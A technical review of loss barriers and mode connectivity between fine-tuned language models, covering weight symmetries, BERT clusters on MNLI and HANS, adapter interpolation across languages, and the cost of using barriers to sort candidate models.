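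Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and nearly all current language models, have symmetries besides neuron order. For example, an attention head scores how relevant each word is to every other word using a matrix of query weights and a matrix of key weights, which affect the scores only through their product. In a head so small that each matrix is a single number, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 give the same product as −2 and −3. The two heads compute the same scores, but averaging them gives weights of 0 and 0, so every word gets the same score, and reordering neurons can't fix this.

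For full-sized matrices, multiply the query weights W_Q by the transpose of any invertible matrix U, and the key weights W_K by the inverse of U. The changes cancel:

$$(W_Q U^{\top})(W_K U^{-1})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort such symmetries into four nested classes:

- Permutations reorder neurons.
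- Semi-permutations also split a neuron or an attention head into weighted copies whose contributions add up to the original. For neurons, this works only with certain activation functions.
- Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. If all the layers use the rotated coordinates, the output doesn't change.
- Invertible transformations include the changes to query and key weights above.

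They trained small transformers from different random starting weights and measured the barriers after several kinds of alignment. Their strongest method trains the alignment by repeatedly drawing a mixed model from near the middle of the line, computing its loss, and adjusting the alignment to lower that loss.

| Alignment | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, book text |
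|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, with only reordering in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotation of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

In the image transformers, reordering neurons only shrank the barrier, and the rotation removed it. Transformers can therefore be connected even if a barrier remains after reordering. This weakens any claim that a barrier remained after alignment if the alignment only reordered neurons, including the claims about BERT.

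It is less clear how much this matters for fine-tuned copies. Those networks started from different random weights, so their internal coordinates were unrelated, whereas the BERT copies started with identical coordinates. Two neurons can't be partly swapped, and fine-tuning is unlikely to swap them completely. But a rotation can be arbitrarily small, so the copies could have rotated slightly relative to each other without any neurons swapping. Small rotations can matter, too. Theus and colleagues found that the rotation from matching weights differed from the trained one mostly by angles under 45 degrees, and that difference accounts for most of the gap between 0.36 and zero on CIFAR-10.

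One reason to expect little drift along symmetries is that the loss stays constant in those directions, so the gradient has no component along them. But Juneja and colleagues used AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately and can therefore still push the weights along a symmetry. To test whether symmetries explain the barriers, one could train an alignment with rotations between BERT copies from different clusters. If the barriers disappeared while the difference on HANS remained, the barriers would be due to the choice of coordinates. Theus and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned models or unfamiliar inputs.

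Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out how the symmetries of an attention layer depend on how it encodes word position. Older transformers such as BERT add a position signal to the input, which doesn't change the symmetries. Many newer language models use rotary encoding, which puts a rotation between the query and key weights. The rotation depends on how far apart the two words are, so the matrices in the equation above cancel only if U commutes with every such rotation. For a head of size 64, the size used in the smaller BERT, U has 4,096 free entries without rotary encoding and only 64 with it. Models with rotary encoding therefore have far fewer ways to compute the same function with different weights, so there are fewer ways for a barrier between two of them to arise without a difference in strategy.

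Tran and colleagues also show that differences in the order of the heads account for less of the loss barrier than differences in the weights inside each head. They replaced the first attention layer of a trained network with random weights, retrained that layer several times, and compared the results. Matching only the order of the heads left roughly 60% to 90% of the barrier. Aligning the weights inside each head as well left 7% to 12%. When they re-randomized and retrained the whole network, they found straight low-loss paths only on small datasets, and barriers remained on ImageNet and three large text collections.

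They don't conclude that the large networks are truly disconnected, because nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, and even with such a list, nobody could generally prove that an alignment was the best possible. Lubana and colleagues' conjecture applies only to barriers that remain after allowing for symmetries, so no one can currently confirm that it applies to a given barrier between transformers.

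Researchers can, however, check for real differences without finding the right alignment by using centred kernel alignment. This score for how similar two networks' activations are doesn't change if one network's neurons are reordered or its activations are rotated. Kwok and colleagues used it on the last attention block of BERT models fine-tuned on two of the tasks, and found that models with higher barriers between them also had less similar activations. If the barriers came only from symmetries, this pattern should not have appeared. The comparison used ordinary inputs, though, so it shows that the models compute differently but not that this affects generalization.

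### Artefacts of averaging

The mixed model can also perform badly because of the averaging itself. Jordan and colleagues found that averaged neurons lose about 30% of their variance in independently trained image networks. Matched neurons in fine-tuned copies of BERT should be much more closely correlated, at least in the early layers. With a correlation of 0.95, a neuron would lose only 2.5% of its variance. BERT also rescales its activations in every layer, which should stop small losses from building up. This is an estimate, because none of the BERT studies measured the variance along the line between the models. Even if the estimate is wrong, the lost variance would not be purely an artefact of averaging, because it occurs only when matched neurons respond differently to the same inputs.

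A rise in loss may also reflect lower confidence instead of worse answers. With two labels, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.6 are both right, but their losses are 0.11 and 0.51. Mixing two models could therefore produce a barrier in loss but not in accuracy. Lower confidence explains at most part of the barriers between the MNLI copies, because Juneja and colleagues found that the mixed models on the barriers were also less accurate on MNLI.

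Accuracy can also drop when the loss barrier is small. In some of Hepburn and colleagues' experiments, the loss barrier was between 0.1 and 1, which they call small, but the mixed models were up to 15% less accurate than the two original models. It is therefore worth plotting both loss and accuracy before calling two models connected. Hepburn and colleagues also warn that a flat line on test data may be a plateau caused by overfitting and not a sign of true connectivity.

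The convexity gap counts humps between two dips, so it is useful only if the dips are meaningful. *BUMP* tested points near the ends of the line between independently trained image networks after alignment. Moving 10% of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average for the widest networks in the main comparison. Moving the same distance in a random direction or towards a scrambled version of the other network didn't help, so the improvement depends on moving towards another trained model. This is mild evidence that the dips carry real information, although the paper measured accuracy, not loss, and its networks shared no pretraining.

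### Models without a barrier

Researchers studying BERT and those studying planted shortcuts both found curved paths of low loss between models that behave differently, so sharing a basin can imply similar generalization only if basins are defined by straight lines. Even then, there is much less evidence that models without a barrier between them generalize alike than that models with a barrier generalize differently. Some readers have overstated this work by summing it up as showing that two models lie in the same basin if and only if they generalize alike.

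The MNLI models in the larger cluster clearly don't all apply a single strategy to the same degree. Their scores on the lexical overlap part of HANS have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, more than half the difference between the two cluster averages. This isn't a clean test, because some pairs in that cluster have small gaps between them.

Juneja and colleagues came closer to a clean test by changing the fine-tuning method. They first trained only the new classifier, keeping BERT's weights fixed, and then trained the whole network. Training the classifier alone is a convex problem, so all the runs should begin the second stage from about the same place. The convexity gaps became much smaller and the two clusters disappeared, leaving one slight outlier. However, the distribution of lexical overlap scores on HANS shifted only a little, which suggests that the basins were not the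 main source of variation in those scores. Juneja and colleagues propose that models trained this way are more alike and would gain less from being combined, but the HANS scores offer little support for that.

Evidence from ensembles is mixed. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, and it works best when they make different mistakes. Hepburn and colleagues made two copies of an untrained image network and trained each on a different part of the data. In some experiments the two parts were random halves. In others, one half had mostly the digits 0 to 4 and the other mostly 5 to 9, or the two copies were trained on satellite images taken in different bands of light. The researchers counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, such as both labeling a dog a cat, and how often they gave different wrong answers, such as a cat and a horse. Models from the same basin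 shared mistakes more often than models from different basins.

This supports a link between barriers and behaviour, but only as a tendency. Networks in the same basin didn't make all the same mistakes, and the results don't cover pretrained models or diagnostic sets. Hepburn and colleagues also found that smaller learning rates and larger batches made barriers less likely when the data differed, so the absence of a barrier may partly reflect those training settings. Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches make training more stable, but in an appendix they report that larger batches led to higher barriers.

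Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them still had measurably different activations, and they suggest that such networks get different examples right. They cite Lion, Noci and colleagues' *How good is a single basin?* (2024) as evidence that models from one basin can be as diverse as models from several. If that is true for fine-tuned language models, a developer could find varied models without crossing a barrier.

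The answer also depends on how finely one distinguishes strategies. Under Lubana and colleagues' strict definition, few pairs of real models would have the same mechanism. If a strategy is a broad habit, such as usually treating shared words as proof of entailment, then most of the 100 copies share one but apply it to different degrees. Under either definition, a basin need not correspond to an algorithm. Comparing the later layers of high and low scorers suggests that the two groups compute somewhat different things, but HANS scores alone can't determine which models share an algorithm.

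### What one can infer

The figures for the MNLI clusters give a rough idea of how well a barrier indicates a difference in strategy. If the scores in each cluster follow a bell curve, two copies from the larger cluster differ by about 12 percentage points on average on the lexical overlap part of HANS, while a copy from the larger cluster and one from the smaller cluster differ by about 21. Copies from different clusters are therefore more likely to behave very differently, but two copies from the same cluster often differ a good deal too.

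Membership in the smaller cluster is more informative than membership in the larger one. Learning that a copy belongs to the smaller cluster raises the chance of a score of 16% or less from about 20% to near certainty, while learning that it belongs to the larger one lowers the chance only to about 10%. These figures come from the same copies that defined the clusters, so they would probably be somewhat worse on a new set. They also depend on using HANS to identify the bad cluster.

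A barrier between two fine-tuned models shows directly that some mixtures of their weights do worse on familiar data than expected from the performance of the two models, and that no single convex basin contains both. If the models started from the same weights and their activations also differ, it is reasonable to infer that they compute different functions. Concluding that they generalize differently requires further evidence, which is fairly good for the MNLI copies and weak for the QQP models. In both cases, distance in weight space might explain the pattern equally well. A barrier also does not show which model generalizes better.

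If there is no barrier between two models, a developer can expect a model with their averaged weights to do about as well as they do on familiar data. The two models will probably share somewhat more mistakes than models with a barrier between them. But a good HANS score for one model is only weak evidence that another model in the same basin will score well, so the developer would have to test both.

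## Do separate basins appear in larger and longer-pretrained models?

The two MNLI clusters come from copies of one pretrained model, the smaller BERT from 2018. Current language models are much larger, have trained on far more text, and usually answer in words, without a new classifier layer. If the clusters result from limited pretraining, they may matter little for the models developers fine-tune today.

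A newer model might not show the whole pattern. Its fine-tuned copies might have no barriers between them, they might have barriers that don't sort them into groups, or they might form groups that all behave alike on diagnostic sets. Most research on newer models has measured only barriers, which can show that fine-tuned copies are separated but not that they generalize differently.

### RoBERTa

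Juneja and colleagues repeated their MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective and settings. The convexity gaps between its fine-tuned copies were about as large as those between the BERT copies. However, when the researchers sorted the copies by their score on the lexical overlap part of HANS, the heat map showed no clear blocks. The RoBERTa copies also did significantly better on those examples than the BERT copies. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters like BERT's may indicate that a model would still benefit from more pretraining.

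The gaps were still there in RoBERTa, so this doesn't show that longer pretraining brings all copies into one basin. But the gaps didn't match the HANS scores. Perhaps too few copies relied heavily on word overlap to form their own group. Or the copies may form groups that differ in something HANS doesn't test. Such groups would be hard to see in a heat map sorted by HANS score, because their members would be scattered across the rows.

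RoBERTa also differs from BERT in more than the length of pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

### Training the classifier layer first

BERT's clusters also disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new classifier before fine-tuning the whole model. This procedure, called linear probing then full fine-tuning (LP-FT), comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and underperform out-of-distribution*. Their analysis showed that training everything at once distorts pretrained features because it rescales them instead of learning new ones.

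One can see why a random classifier might send copies in different directions. Suppose the classifier computes a score s = v · h, where h is the list of features that BERT passes to it and v is its list of weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{dL}{ds}\,v$$

so the first training step pushes the features along v, which is random. With invented numbers, if one copy starts with v = (1, 0) and another with v = (0, 1), the first step pushes on feature 1 in one copy and on feature 2 in the other. Under LP-FT, v is already nearly the same in every copy by the time BERT's own weights start to move.

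The CoLA models are evidence that this isn't the only cause, because their barriers were stronger with the script that gave every copy the same starting classifier.

A newer language model that answers "entailment" in words has no randomly initialized classifier layer. If the random classifier caused much of the split in BERT, we should expect less of a split in such models, whatever their size.

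### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

Changing the seed changes thousands of training steps at once, which makes it hard to tell how easily a run can end up in a different place. Kwok and colleagues adapted Frankle and colleagues' method of splitting a training run so that the two copies differ by a single small change:

1. Choose the starting weights, either random or pretrained.
2. Train the network for t steps.
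3. Make a copy and add a small change to the copy's weights.
4. Train both networks to the end on the same examples, in the same order and with the same random alterations.
5. Measure the barrier between the finished networks, using the training loss at eleven points on the line.

The change in the third step is

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is the direction of the change and σ its size. If σ = 0.01, the change is about 1% as large as the network's random starting weights. Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of direction. One was the gradient from a random batch of training examples, which amounts to one extra training step. The other was random noise in all directions. As a check, they confirmed that without any change the two networks finish exactly identical.

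The method measures how large a change to the weights it takes to create a barrier at each stage of training. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough, even though the change was smaller than hardware rounding noise. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training, and halfway through, only a change of about 10% of the starting weights still created a barrier.

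These barriers should be lower than those between ordinary reruns, which receive different noise at every step. Kwok and colleagues confirmed this on ResNet-20 with pushes about as large as the noise from one training step. The comparison need not hold for larger pushes. If two copies of a pretrained model separate only after a push of 10%, ordinary reruns with new seeds might well stay together.

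### The effect of pretraining length

For image classifiers, more pretraining made fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. When fine-tuning started from a checkpoint saved 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers resembled those of training from scratch, but when it started from the end of pretraining, the barriers were almost zero for perturbations of up to 1%.

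For text, they used MultiBERT, a set of BERT reproductions with checkpoints saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned the checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps on five tasks each. Earlier pushes during fine-tuning always led to larger barriers, but longer pretraining did not consistently make the barriers smaller. On two tasks, QNLI and RTE, the longest-pretrained checkpoint had the largest barriers. RTE is a small natural language inference dataset. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and its makers also present it as an inference task.

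Kwok and colleagues speculate that the last checkpoint had overfitted to the pretraining data, which made it brittle. They cite *Overtrained language models are harder to fine-tune* (2025) for a similar effect. As evidence, they point to the accuracy of the three checkpoints before fine-tuning, which was lowest for the last one:

| Task | Pretraining steps | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Test loss after |
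|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 20,000 | 54% | 84% | 0.38 |
| QNLI | 200,000 | 52% | 89% | 0.32 |
| QNLI | 2 million | 44% | 91% | 0.26 |
| RTE | 20,000 | 53% | 64% | 1.13 |
| RTE | 200,000 | 53% | 64% | 1.06 |
| RTE | 2 million | 47% | 66% | 0.86 |

This is weak evidence. Before fine-tuning, the classifier layer has random weights, so its accuracy on a two-way choice is mostly luck. The losses were 0.70 to 0.75, slightly above the 0.69 of a model that gives each answer a probability of one half. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most accurate of the three on both tasks. It also had the largest barriers, and overfitting doesn't obviously explain that combination.

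Vision transformers gave a similar result. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned four of them, with 86 million to 632 million weights, on CIFAR-100. The largest barriers came from one of the two smallest models, which had received extra training on ImageNet after its original pretraining. These barriers were about ten times as large as those of the model of the same size without the extra training. The researchers treat the extra training as longer pretraining, though it also changed the task, from sorting images into the many classes of the full collection to sorting them into those of a smaller one. Barriers did not simply grow or shrink with model size.

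OLMo-1B is the closest case to a current language model, since it predicts the next word, as today's chat models do. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from checkpoints saved after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining. Later checkpoints again led to higher barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo adds no new classifier layer, so a random classifier can't be the cause of the higher barriers here.

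These results count against a prediction in the Alignment Forum post on path dependence that fine-tuning would become path independent for models pretrained close to convergence. MultiBERT went through its data about 100 times, which should be close enough to convergence to test this, and the results on QNLI and RTE were the opposite of the prediction.

Kwok and colleagues' results don't contradict the RoBERTa result. Fine-tuned RoBERTa models still had barriers between them but no longer formed clusters, and Kwok and colleagues measured only barriers. They ran no diagnostic sets, and because of limited computing power they left out MNLI and QQP, the two tasks on which Juneja and colleagues had found clusters of more than one model. The models in each of their pairs also differ only by a single perturbation, and each figure for a fine-tuned model averages only two runs. So the experiment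 shows that barriers survive long pretraining, but not whether the models on either side follow different strategies. Fine-tuning all the MultiBERT checkpoints on MNLI and testing the resulting models on HANS would answer that.

### English and target-language adapters

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, looked for barriers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are much larger models that had already been instruction-tuned. They used LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that are trained while the pretrained weights stay fixed. For each model and task, they trained one adapter on 5,000 English examples and another on 5,000 examples in a target language, drawn from translations of the same English dataset. They then mixed the two adapters in steps of 0.1 and tested each mixture in the target language.

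They wanted to know whether an adapter trained in English also works in another language, such as Bengali, and they treated a connection between the two languages' adapters as a sign that it does. Their criterion for a connection is therefore stricter than the usual one. Performance must not dip along the line between the two adapters, and the English adapter must also do as well in the target language as the adapter trained on that language.

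Nearly every pair passed on natural language inference and question answering, which together covered 51 combinations of model and language. The lines were mostly flat, though in three combinations performance rose somewhat from the English adapter to the other one.

This is probably the best evidence that the split in BERT fades in larger models. BERT split most clearly on natural language inference, and here even adapters trained on different languages stay connected. But the setup differs from the BERT experiments in several ways that make barriers less likely. The models generate the label as text, so there is no randomly initialized classifier. The adapters learned from 5,000 examples and changed only a small set of added weights, whereas the BERT copies changed all their weights over three passes through MNLI. Lee and colleagues also scored the mixtures by accuracy, which can stay flat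 while the loss rises.

Mathematics looked different. Lee and colleagues kept only those combinations in which the target-language adapter beat the original model on MGSM, a set of 250 word problems per language. Only four passed, none of them from Gemma. For most languages, fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had made the model worse. The barrier in the table is the largest shortfall of the mixed adapter below the straight mix of the two accuracies, in percentage points:

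| Model and language | Accuracy of the English adapter | Barrier | Accuracy along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 46.0% | 11.0 | Dips between two similar ends |
| Qwen3 8B, Thai | 69.6% | 7.4 | Dips between two similar ends |
| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 48.8% | 6.2 | Rises towards the Bengali adapter |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 22.8% | 16.2 | Rises steeply towards the Swahili adapter |

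Only the first two rows show a barrier in the usual sense, where mixing two equally good adapters gives a worse one. In the last two rows, the English adapter is worse in the target language, and accuracy improves as its share of the mixture shrinks.

The barrier formula doesn't distinguish these cases, and the highest barrier in the table comes from a curve that only rises. Suppose the English adapter scores 20%, the Swahili adapter scores 50%, and the adapter halfway between them scores 25%. The average of the two endpoints is 35%, so the barrier is 10 points, even though the halfway adapter is better than the English one. A curve like this may just mean that a model needs most of the Swahili adapter before it can solve a whole problem. The claim that adapters for mathematics largely fail to connect therefore rests on two dips and two cases where the adapters differ in skill.

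The measurements are also noisy. An accuracy near 50% on 250 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, and defining the barrier as the largest of several noisy shortfalls biases it upwards. The dips of 7 and 11 points are probably real. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on eight languages and again reported that the adapters for mathematics were not connected, but the average barrier was only 2.9 points, or about seven problems.

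### Repairing the connection

Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the barriers by further training the English adapter on 500 mathematics examples in the target language, changing only the early, middle or final third of the layers. Changing the early or middle layers connected most of the pairs. The exception was Swahili on Qwen3 8B, where accuracy still rose along the line but less steeply. Changing the final layers helped least.

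They explain this with a theory that multilingual models translate the input into a mostly language-independent form in the early layers, reason about it in the middle layers, and turn the result back into the original language in the final layers. By this account, the English adapter was weaker at reading and reasoning in the new language but not at writing in it. They call this explanation suggestive, because the theory describes pretrained models and may not apply to adapters. When they made the middle group of layers larger, changing the early layers helped less, so the boundary between the roles isn't sharp.

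The repair is more interesting as evidence of how separate the two adapters were. If 500 examples and a third of the layers are enough to connect them, the barrier did little to obstruct further training. By contrast, the BERT copies near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training went on. The comparison is loose, because those copies kept training on the same data, while the English adapter was trained on new data of the kind the other adapter had learned from.

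A smaller barrier doesn't always mean a better adapter, either. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the middle layers 500 more English problems and no target-language data. The average barrier across the four pairs fell from 10.2 to 8.4 points, and average accuracy rose from 46.8% to 47.8%. Only Bengali on Qwen3 8B improved in accuracy, from 48.8% to 57.2%, while the other three pairs lost between 0.4 and 2.8 points. With Qwen3 1.7B, training the early layers on ordinary text in the target language halved the average barrier, from 2.9 to 1.4 points, but accuracy fell from 36.7% to 27.6%. The barrier formula compares the mixed adapter with its two ends, so making one end worse can shrink the barrier.

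### Other reasons for barriers between adapters

Lee and colleagues trained the two adapters in each pair on data in different languages and used the same random seed throughout. A barrier between the adapters is therefore not evidence that otherwise identical runs can reach different basins by chance. To find out how much the language contributes, one would also need to measure the barrier between two English adapters trained with different seeds.

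LoRA itself can also create a barrier. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. Lee and colleagues' formula mixes the adapters' parameters, which suggests that they averaged the B matrices and the A matrices separately. Halfway between two adapters, that gives

$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac14\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

Averaging the two products would give ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The two results agree if the adapters have the same A or the same B. If the adapters have nothing in common and the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ are close to zero, the mixed adapter has only half its intended strength, and the model moves back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning. On the four mathematics pairs, the original model was 8 to 30 points worse than the target-language adapter, so a weakened adapter could produce a dip even if the two adapters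 use the same strategy.

This is less of a problem if both adapters started from the same matrices, as they probably did given the shared seed. Mixing the adapters' matrix products instead of their factors would rule it out. The flat lines on the other two tasks suggest the effect is small there, but those tasks may also depend less on the adapter.

### Runs that learn the same change

Fine-tuning may also change large models in such a simple way that independent runs have little room to differ. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters on 18 language models from seven families and separated what each adapter does into two parts. If z(x) is the list of numbers that a weight matrix receives for input x, μ is its average over many inputs, and ΔW = BA is the change that the adapter makes to the matrix, the adapter adds

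$$\Delta W z(x) = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W\big(z(x)-\mu\big)$$

The first term is the same for every input, while the second depends on the input. On 17 tasks that test knowledge and reasoning, the first term alone kept 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning on average. The second alone kept 61%, so their effects overlap.

They then trained the constant part directly, as a "shift adapter", which is one list of numbers per layer that the model adds to its activations whatever the input. Its average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models, although it has far fewer weights (about 40,000 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA). The shift adapters also pointed in roughly the same direction as the constant part of the LoRA adapters, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for LoRA adapters with random weights.

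Gröger and colleagues also averaged shift adapters from separate runs. In four model families with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, they trained three shift adapters per behaviour, each on a different set of eight examples, and averaged the three. The behaviours included traits, such as answering in a given language or persona, and simple transformations of the input, such as returning its last word. They compared the average with a typical single adapter by how much of the improvement from full training each one kept:

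| Behaviour | Single shift adapter | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 47% | 59% |
| Transformations | 65% | 66% |
| Looking up words in an arbitrary table | 10% | 7% |

On traits, the average beat a single adapter in all four families. Scaling a single adapter to the same length as the average brought it only to 50%, so most of the gain came from a better direction. The average of three models lies at the center of the triangle they form, where Juneja and colleagues had found raised loss even among BERT copies with similar HANS scores. The averaged adapters showed no sign of such a rise for traits or transformations.

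The lookup table is the exception, and it helps explain the other results. Its entries were arbitrary, so a model could learn them only from its examples, and the three adapters had seen different entries. Averaging the adapters therefore mixed different knowledge. For traits and transformations, the original model already had the required ability, and each run only had to find a way to activate it.

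This supports the single-basin view for fine-tuning that draws out existing abilities, but a shift adapter may have too few weights to reach separate basins. LoRA and full fine-tuning are less constrained. Only the smaller part of the change varies with the input, but one run could learn a shortcut there while another doesn't. The 17 tasks measure accuracy on familiar kinds of questions, which would not reveal such a difference.

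The same researchers tested how the constant part develops during pretraining by counting how many of 42 non-Latin writing systems they could train checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to answer in. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 or 41 of them, while a shift adapter succeeded with only 5 or 6. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter succeeded with 41. Early in pretraining, most of the writing systems required changes that depended on the input, but later a constant shift was enough for nearly all of them.

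This suggests that separate runs should agree more as pretraining gets longer, yet Kwok and colleagues found larger barriers in the later checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The two results may be compatible because the tasks were quite different. Answering in Thai script mostly means switching on one ability, while solving a word problem takes several steps that can each go wrong. Two runs could also learn nearly the same constant push and still have a barrier between them because of the smaller, input-dependent part.

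### What the pretrained model makes easy to learn

Juneja and colleagues suggested that the pull towards certain basins might depend on which features a pretrained model already represents. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) give evidence that such features affect how fine-tuned models generalize. They took facts that a model knows, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested it on the others. If it generalized, a model trained to answer "crab" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich.

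All the models learned their training examples perfectly, but they varied widely in how well they generalized. The best predictor of generalization was how easily a linear classifier could extract the original fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 70 kinds of fact, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after accounting for how well the model could recall the fact, how often the places appeared in the pretraining text, and the number of answers and training examples. The correlation barely changed with new fine-tuning seeds and new random labels.

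The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. When a model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, "Asia" was more often among the linear classifier's top guesses for Munich than among the original model's. So even a fine-tuned model's errors partly depend on what was easy to read from the model before fine-tuning. However, the correlation compares kinds of fact, so it doesn't measure how often two seeds disagree about the same fact.

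This may explain the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, though that is a guess. If one rule is much easier to read from the pretrained model than the others, nearly every copy should learn it whatever its seed, and the copies should not split into separate basins. If two rules are about equally easy, the seed could determine which one a copy learns. For the smaller BERT on MNLI, those two rules may have been word overlap and sentence structure, and longer pretraining may have made sentence structure easier to read in RoBERTa. If so, copies of a larger model could share a basin on MNLI but split on a harder task with two competing rules.

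## Using barriers to sort a pool of candidates

If fine-tuned copies of a model split between competing rules, barriers might let a developer find the split without knowing what the rules are. The developer can measure a barrier with only the models and some familiar examples, but to build a diagnostic set, someone must first think of the shortcut it tests for.

### The sorting procedure

Juneja and colleagues measured barriers between models whose diagnostic scores they could look up. For a pool of unknown candidates, their method would go like this:

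1. Fine-tune the candidates from the same pretrained weights with different seeds, and drop any that do poorly on ordinary validation data.
2. For each pair, mix the weights in steps of 0.1 and measure the loss of every mixture on the same few hundred familiar examples.
3. Compute each pair's convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line.
4. Put the gaps in a table, look for blocks of well-connected models, and run the clustering.
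5. Pick a model from near the centre of each cluster, plus any model that connects poorly to all the others, and stress-test these few on unfamiliar inputs.

With two clusters, someone has to examine only two models closely instead of 100. They could run both on unlabelled sentence pairs and read the ones where the answers differ. Ordinary MNLI pairs would work poorly for this, because any two BERT copies disagree on about 7% of them and very few contain the swapped subjects and objects that separate the clusters. Pairs with shuffled words would reveal the difference much faster, but the examiner would need to suspect already that word order matters.

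One model per cluster is probably enough to detect a difference as large as the one on MNLI. If the scores in each cluster are normally distributed, a random model from the larger cluster does worse on the lexical overlap part of HANS than a random model from the smaller one only about 4% of the time. But one model's score is a poor estimate of the other scores in its cluster, because they vary so much.

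### What sorting costs

Juneja and colleagues used about 500 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one graphics processor) to fine-tune 100 QQP models. Interpolating between all pairs of models and evaluating the mixtures took another 114, so sorting added less than a quarter to the compute used for training. On CoLA, which has much less training data, they needed only about 10 GPU-hours to fine-tune 48 models but 28 to compare them.

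These figures work out to 83 seconds per pair for the larger pools and 89 for CoLA. The number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size, so comparing ten candidates takes about one GPU-hour. Comparing a thousand would take about 11,500 GPU-hours, more than twice the time needed to fine-tune them on QQP.

The cost is easier to compare with that of a diagnostic test if we count forward passes, meaning runs of one model on one example. Juneja and colleagues don't give this number, but it follows from their settings. A pool of 100 has 4,950 pairs, each line has nine points between its ends, and they evaluated each point on 512 examples:

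$$4{,}950 \times 9 \times 512 \approx 22.8 \text{ million}$$

The part of HANS where the lexical overlap heuristic fails has 5,000 examples, so testing 100 models on it takes 500,000 passes. A developer who already has one reference model from each of two clusters can compare each candidate with only those two models, which takes 100 × 2 × 9 × 512, or about 0.9 million passes.

| Method, for 100 candidates | Forward passes | What the developer needs beforehand |
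|---|---|---|
| All pairs, 512 examples | 22.8 million | Familiar labelled data |
| All pairs, 256 examples | 11.4 million | Familiar labelled data |
| All of HANS | 3 million | HANS |
| Each candidate against two reference models | 0.9 million | A known model from each cluster |
| HANS, lexical overlap cases where the heuristic fails | 0.5 million | HANS |

Comparing all pairs therefore takes about 46 times as many passes as the relevant part of HANS. The real difference in compute is probably larger, because comparing pairs also requires building and loading 44,550 mixed models, while the HANS test requires loading only 100 models. A rough diagnostic set with 500 examples per model would take only 50,000 passes, and a score near 28% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

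Nobody has tested the shortcut with reference models. It should work for candidates near the centre of a cluster and be unreliable near the boundary, because some gaps within a cluster are as large as some gaps between clusters. A candidate with a large gap to both references might belong to a cluster the developer hasn't seen before. Finding the first references still requires a full comparison of an earlier pool.

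The diagnostic test is also more useful for choosing a copy. With HANS scores for all 100 copies, a developer can choose the one that gets 55% of the lexical overlap cases right. With the clusters alone, the developer can at best drop the 12 copies in the smaller cluster, which raises the pool's average score from 28% to 30%. This mainly helps avoid the worst copies, roughly halving the chance of choosing one that scores 16% or less. The developer would still need another test to learn that the smaller cluster is the worse one.

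### Cheaper versions

Developers can sort the models using the data they fine-tuned them on, which leaves the validation set free for other decisions. When Juneja and colleagues recomputed the MNLI gaps on the training data, they again found a strong relation with lexical overlap scores on HANS. Halving the sample to 256 examples halved the number of passes and left every MNLI copy in its cluster. Juneja and colleagues did not report how small the sample can get before the clusters break up.

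Distance in weight space takes less compute than any of these methods because it needs no forward passes, and it separated the MNLI and QQP models as well as the convexity gap did. One could compute all the distances first, then check for a barrier between the apparent groups by interpolating between only a few models from each. Distance and barrier were poorly correlated on the other BERT tasks that Kwok and colleagues tried, so a pool that shows no groups by distance might still have barriers.

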